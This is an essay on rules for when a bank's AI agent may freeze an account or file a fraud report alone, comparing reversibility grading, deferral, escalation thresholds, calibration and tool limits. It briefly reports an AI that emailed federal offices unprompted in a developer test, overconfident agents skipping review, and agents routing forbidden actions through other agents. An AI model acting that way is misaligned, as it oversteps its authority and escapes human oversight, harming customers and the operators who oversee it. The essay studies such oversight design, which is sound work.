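Engineers, banks and governments have begun to propose rules for what an agent may do on its own. Some proposals base the decision on how hard an action is to undo, and others on how sure the agent is. To compare them, suppose an agent at the bank in the opening section receives a flag that puts the chance of fraud at 60%. The agent can freeze the account or file a suspicious-activity report with the authorities.

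At that bank, a wrongful freeze does $500 of harm and a missed fraud loses $2,000. If the chance of fraud really is 60%, it is above the 20% threshold for freezing but below the 68% at which the agent should freeze without checking first.

### Grading actions by how hard they are to undo

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that a bank write a profile for every agent it uses. Michael Hsu formerly led the OCC, the regulator that fined Bank of America over its benefit cards. A profile states how much the agent does without a person, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls limit it. The proposal sorts actions into twelve classes:

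| Class of action | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Read; analyze | Look up transactions; calculate a score | Not applicable |
| Draft; recommend | Draft a report; suggest how to resolve a case | Fully reversible |
| Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| Make a limited transaction | Place a hold; block a card | Partially reversible |
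| Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| File with a regulator | File a suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| Delegate | Create another agent | Adds to other risks |

Freezing an account is closest to placing a hold or blocking a card. The paper's sample profile for an agent that handles money-laundering alerts forbids it to freeze accounts, file reports, close cases or contact customers. The agent may only read records, analyze them, draft a narrative and recommend what to do. It would investigate the 60% flag and send a recommendation to an analyst, and it would do the same with a 10% or a 95% flag, because its permissions don't depend on confidence.

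The sample is only an illustration. A profile records the limits a bank has chosen and lets the bank or an outside assessor test whether they work, but it doesn't set out which limits the bank should choose. So a bank could write a valid profile for an agent that freezes accounts by itself. The paper also describes a model that declines card payments within milliseconds under preset rules.

The labels can also hide harm to the customer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes criteria for automating software security work, ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". That holds for a bank that freezes an account by mistake, but not for the customer whose rent payment bounced as a result. Hsu and colleagues partly address this by having the profile record an agent's effect on customers separately, but they leave fairness and consumer compliance to other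 frameworks.

Proposals differ on whether sending an email is reversible. Singapore's guidance on agents lists sending communications among its irreversible actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats an email as reversible in its example of a public office whose agent forwards incoming documents to the responsible department. That makes sense in this example because staff who receive a misdirected document can send it on, but it would not for an email telling an employer that someone is suspected of fraud.

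A more useful label would describe what the affected person is likely to lose before anyone reverses the action. A one-hour freeze and a nine-day freeze would then count as different actions, even though the bank can lift both just as easily.

### Waiting instead of allowing or denying

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies a system that checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect. The system can allow the action, deny it, change it, ask a person to approve it or defer it. It must defer in three situations:

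- a rule depends on information that the system doesn't have yet
- two rules of equal priority conflict
- the system's confidence score, if it has one, is below a level set by the operator

A deferred action waits for more information, and so do any later actions that depend on it. If the deadline passes before the information arrives, the system denies the action by default. It may never allow an action just because time has run out.

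If the operator requires 80% confidence, the agent delays the freeze on the 60% flag while it looks for evidence, such as a payroll record showing that the customer has changed jobs. The operator would have to set this up deliberately, because AARM's score measures confidence in the ruling on the action, not the chance that a customer is a fraudster.

AARM mainly protects the organization that runs the agent. It compares each action with what the user asked for, which helps stop a hijacked agent. But an agent told to freeze fraudulent accounts is still following instructions when it freezes an honest customer's account by mistake. AARM protects that customer only if the organization writes rules for her benefit, such as requiring a payroll check before any freeze.

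Denying the action at the deadline is safe only if doing nothing is safe. The table uses the bank's earlier costs, including $15 for a check, $40 for a human review and $10 of harm to an honest customer from a short hold.

| What happens to the flag | Average cost if 60% of such flags are right | Average cost if 8.7% are right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent freezes the account at once | $200 | $457 |
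| The deferral expires and the agent never freezes the account | $1,200 | $174 |
| The agent defers the freeze for a check, and half the money leaves meanwhile | $685 | $133 |
| The agent holds the payment during the check | $149 | $64 |
| The agent holds the payment while a person reviews the case | $106 | $62 |

If 60% of such flags are right, deferring the freeze while money leaves the account costs more than three times as much as freezing at once. Freezing at once costs less even if only about 5% of the money would leave during the check. Deferring the freeze but holding the payment solves this, and it costs less than an immediate freeze in both columns, provided the hold is short enough to do only $10 of harm.

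*Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that when a decision is due before a competent person could review it, the operator must either automate the action or do without it. Holding a payment can create time for a review. A report to the authorities is less urgent. US banks generally have 30 days to file one, so waiting while someone checks the flag usually loses little.

Denial by default can also hurt the customer when the deferred action is lifting a freeze, because she still can't use her money. AARM also limits how many actions can wait at once in a session and denies any beyond the limit, so an agent with too many cases waiting might leave other accounts frozen.

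*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach. When a deadline passes, the system reconsiders the action and often pauses it or escalates it to a person. An operator should choose the outcome separately for each kind of action, because denying an account freeze and denying its removal have opposite effects on the customer.

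### Rules for escalating, and the reviewers' workload

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) proposes a fixed rule under which the agent escalates to a person if an action is irreversible, its chance of success is too low or its cost exceeds a limit. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) has the agent consult written rules before each consequential action and escalate if the action is prohibited or irreversible, or if the agent is uncertain. Under either approach, a person decides whether to make a report to the authorities, however confident the agent is. A person also decides whether to freeze the account if the operator requires 80% confidence.

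Rules like these can overwhelm the reviewers. Reviewing the bank's 10,940 flags at ten minutes each would take about 228 people a full working day. With only 28 reviewers, each flag would get about 74 seconds.

One answer is to escalate only when the expected mistake costs more than the reviewer's time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the rule for an agent whose confidence is accurate. The agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

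1 − (cost of review / cost of a mistake)

For a freeze, the required confidence is 1 − 40/500, or 92%, so the agent sends the 60% flag to a person. The rule also applies to dismissing flags. A missed fraud costs $2,000, so the agent must be 98% sure that a flag is false before dismissing it alone. Because 91.3% of the bank's flags are false, the agent can be only 91.3% sure that an average flag is false, and it would again have to escalate nearly everything.

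Checking the flags first solves most of this problem. A flag that the $15 check clears is about 99% likely to be false, so the agent can dismiss it without a reviewer. Only the roughly 1,350 flags that the check confirms still need a reviewer.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for a junior agent that can consult a senior one. When the junior agent has nearly finished, it should escalate if its confidence is below a threshold, which is the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of a mistake. If the bank's reviewer is right 98% of the time, the threshold for a freeze is 90%. If she is sent so many cases that she has to rush and is right only 65% of the time, the threshold drops to 57%, and an agent with 60% confidence gains nothing by asking her.

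Errico acknowledges "approval and deferral fatigue" and suggests research into approving similar actions in batches. This could work for trivial actions, but a person approving a batch of account freezes would be in much the same position as the doctors who signed off on Cigna's flagged claims.

Hsu and colleagues propose that the bank test the reviewers by sometimes inserting a wrong but harmless recommendation, intercepting it before it takes effect, and recording whether the reviewer caught it. The bank would also track how quickly reviewers approve cases and how often they edit or reject recommendations. If they approve everything by reflex, the profile must classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever the bank's policy says. These checks would expose an overloaded team but wouldn't reduce its work. Hsu and colleagues also say that the cutoffs need testing in the field.

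A reviewer's rejection must also stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from a gate, which controls whether the action goes ahead. An operator can check this by rejecting a test account freeze and seeing whether the account stays open.

### Whether 60% really means 60%

How well a confidence threshold works depends on the accuracy of the probability the agent compares with it. If the bank's detector, like Sharma's classifier, scores cases as if fraud and honesty were equally common, its 60% score means only about a 0.15% chance of fraud. Freezing such an account would cost $499 on average, compared with $3 for ignoring the flag.

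The agent's own confidence can mislead it in the same way. *Act or Escalate?* models an agent that consistently overstates its chance of being right. If it reports 95% when its real chance is 60%, it will clear the 92% threshold and freeze the account without asking for a review. The expected harm is $200, while the review would have cost $40.

Operators can use their own records to correct a detector's scores. For example, they can check how many past flags scored between 55% and 65% turned out to be fraud. The sample should include flags that nobody acted on, or it will be biased in the same way as a count of only the insurance denials that patients appealed. Operators would also have to repeat the check whenever the detector changed, as HMRC's travel matching did when it began to cover five years instead of one.

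An operator can also require the agent to stop for a person before the most serious actions, however confident it is. Safin and Balta call this a *checkpoint*, a fixed step where the work always stops for a person, and distinguish it from escalation, which the agent starts when it is unsure. A properly enforced checkpoint still stops a badly calibrated agent that fails to escalate. Checkpoints suit reports to the authorities, which are much rarer than flags and much harder to take back.

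In Safin and Balta's public office example, the designers removed the checkpoint as the classifier became more accurate and had the agent escalate only low-confidence cases. That was a reasonable choice for forwarding documents, but a bank would need much stronger evidence before doing the same for account freezes.

### What developers and governments tell agents to do

AI developers also give their models general instructions about these situations. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. It also tells Claude to treat instructions in documents or tool outputs as information, not orders. If a fraud flag came with the words "freeze this account", Claude should consider that instruction but would not have to obey it.

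Anthropic tells Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, because it doesn't consider the model's judgment good enough. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tell models not to make themselves enforcers of the law, for example by whistleblowing. They also give tool outputs no authority by default and tell models to limit side effects and make them easier to reverse.

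These instructions address agents that act without permission, such as the one that emailed federal offices in Anthropic's drug company test. They matter less if the bank has authorized its agent to file reports, because reporting a customer on a 60% flag would then be part of its job. The bank still has to decide how much evidence a report needs.

Governments have mostly written guidance for the organizations that deploy agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. It recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, and a reviewer may have to justify a high-risk decision in writing. It also suggests including a confidence score, but a score of 60% could mislead the reviewer if the agent didn't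 report how often such flags had been right.

Under this guidance, a person would need to approve the report because it is an irreversible communication. The freeze would probably need approval too, since the guidance treats actions that could create legal liability as high-stakes.

IMDA includes an example from Dayos, which replaced its internal IT ticketing software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

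| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act alone, with a reviewer auditing a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A fraud team could use the same three questions, but a "fully reversible" label can be wrong. Dayos puts access requests in the top row, yet someone who has read a file still knows what it said after the company withdraws access. An audit two weeks later might be far too late to protect the people whose data were in the file.

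The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, published a framework called SAFR on July 3, 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR checks an agent's identity, its authority, the institution's controls and risk thresholds before each action. It can then approve the action, reject it, send it to a person or allow it while flagging it for monitoring. Allowing an action and monitoring it could suit a short payment hold, but it does little for a customer whom the agent has already reported by mistake.

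Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is a proposal, not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect. Hsu and colleagues write that US federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. So neither country has used these documents to tell banks how sure an agent must be before it freezes an account.

### Making actions easier to undo

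Some designs change what the agent's tools can do, which helps even if the agent misjudges the case. Safin and Balta describe *write staging*, in which the agent's draft has no official effect until someone commits it. The bank's agent could prepare the suspicious-activity report and leave it for an analyst to submit. If the 60% flag turns out to be false, the analyst can delete the draft before anything leaves the bank.

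Staging doesn't work as well for an urgent freeze, since a draft freeze doesn't stop any money. For urgent freezes, the bank could use what Safin and Balta call *tool fencing*, which builds limits into the tool. The tool could accept only one named payment and a hold of at most 60 minutes. If the agent requested an indefinite freeze on the whole account, the tool would reject the request, however confident the agent was. IMDA also prefers fixed limits like this to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow.

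Some fraud will get through when such a hold ends before anyone has reviewed the case. The bank can limit the loss by reviewing the cases with the most money at stake first.

Hsu and colleagues list other limits, including caps on the number and value of transactions, credentials that expire and a tested way to shut the agent down. A cap on how many people an agent can affect would be especially useful if the agent had to wait for results before continuing. If HMRC had paused after its first few hundred child benefit enquiries until it knew how many of those families were eligible, it could have caught the problem after far fewer suspensions.

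The limits must cover every agent in the chain. Hsu and colleagues warn that one agent could gather data, a second prepare a transaction and a third submit it, although none of them could do all three. A bank that forbids its fraud agent to file reports should therefore test whether that agent can get another one to file a report.

### What the evidence covers

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether these designs are workable, not whether they reduce wrongful freezes or reports.

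| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agent profiles (Hsu and colleagues) | A working draft with sample profiles; trials at banks are still to come |
| AARM (Errico) | A specification, with no test results |
| Staging and fencing (Safin and Balta) | Two worked examples from public services, with wider testing left to future work |
| Rules the agent consults before acting (Bandara and colleagues) | Case studies of whether agents followed the rules and escalated correctly |
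| Sorting tasks by risk (Dayos, in IMDA's guidance) | Real use on internal IT tickets |

Bandara and colleagues report that agents complied more consistently when they reasoned about the rules themselves than when outside controls enforced them. But the rule itself may be bad. If it allowed freezes at 60% stated confidence, an agent could comply perfectly and still freeze every honest customer with that score. They also warn that a model may reach different decisions on the same case, which is a good reason to keep fixed limits as well.

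The Dayos example comes from a working system, which saved the company $121,000 a year in licensing costs. The example doesn't include an error rate. The people affected were mostly employees who had asked for help and could report the agent's mistakes, unlike a bank customer who doesn't know about a flag.

A bank could test several of these designs on old fraud cases with known outcomes. It could give each design the same flags and compare wrongful freezes, money lost and hours of review. It would then need a small live trial, with holds instead of freezes, to measure the effect of real delays and tired reviewers.

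### After the agent has made a mistake

Few of these proposals specify how an affected person learns what the agent did. The sample profile from Hsu and colleagues forbids the agent to contact the customer. That is sensible when a warning could tip off a criminal, but the profile doesn't specify who should tell the customer about a freeze. AARM creates a signed record of every decision for the operator rather than the customer. European law lets people contest some automated decisions, but they can't do so until they know a decision was made.

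Safin and Balta come closest in their second example, a tool that matches applicants to public funding. The tool shows each applicant the facts it has drawn from her project description so that she can correct them before the search begins. When it can't determine whether she qualifies for a program, it reports the uncertainty and leaves the final judgment to her. If the bank could safely do something similar, the customer in the opening section could explain that she had changed jobs.

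The correction should also go back to the system that raised the flag. Otherwise the bank's detector may flag the same woman the next night because her new employer is still unfamiliar. Hsu and colleagues use results from an agent's work to decide whether its profile is still valid, but that doesn't correct a detector run by another team or company. Each flag could carry a reference number, which the agent could use to return the outcome and evidence. The agent should also mark whether anyone verified the outcome, because otherwise the detector could learn to repeat the agent's mistakes.

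A correction helps only if the recipient acts on it, and Google ignored the police document that cleared the San Francisco father. The organizations in the chain need to agree in advance who must reopen a case when new evidence arrives, and how quickly.

Withdrawing a report is harder still. US banks can amend a suspicious-activity report, but investigators may already have acted on the original or shared what it said. This is a good reason to require approval before filing, but the bank should remain responsible if the report proves wrong. It should record where it sent the report, send any correction there under the same reference number, and ask the recipient to pass the correction on to anyone else who received the original.
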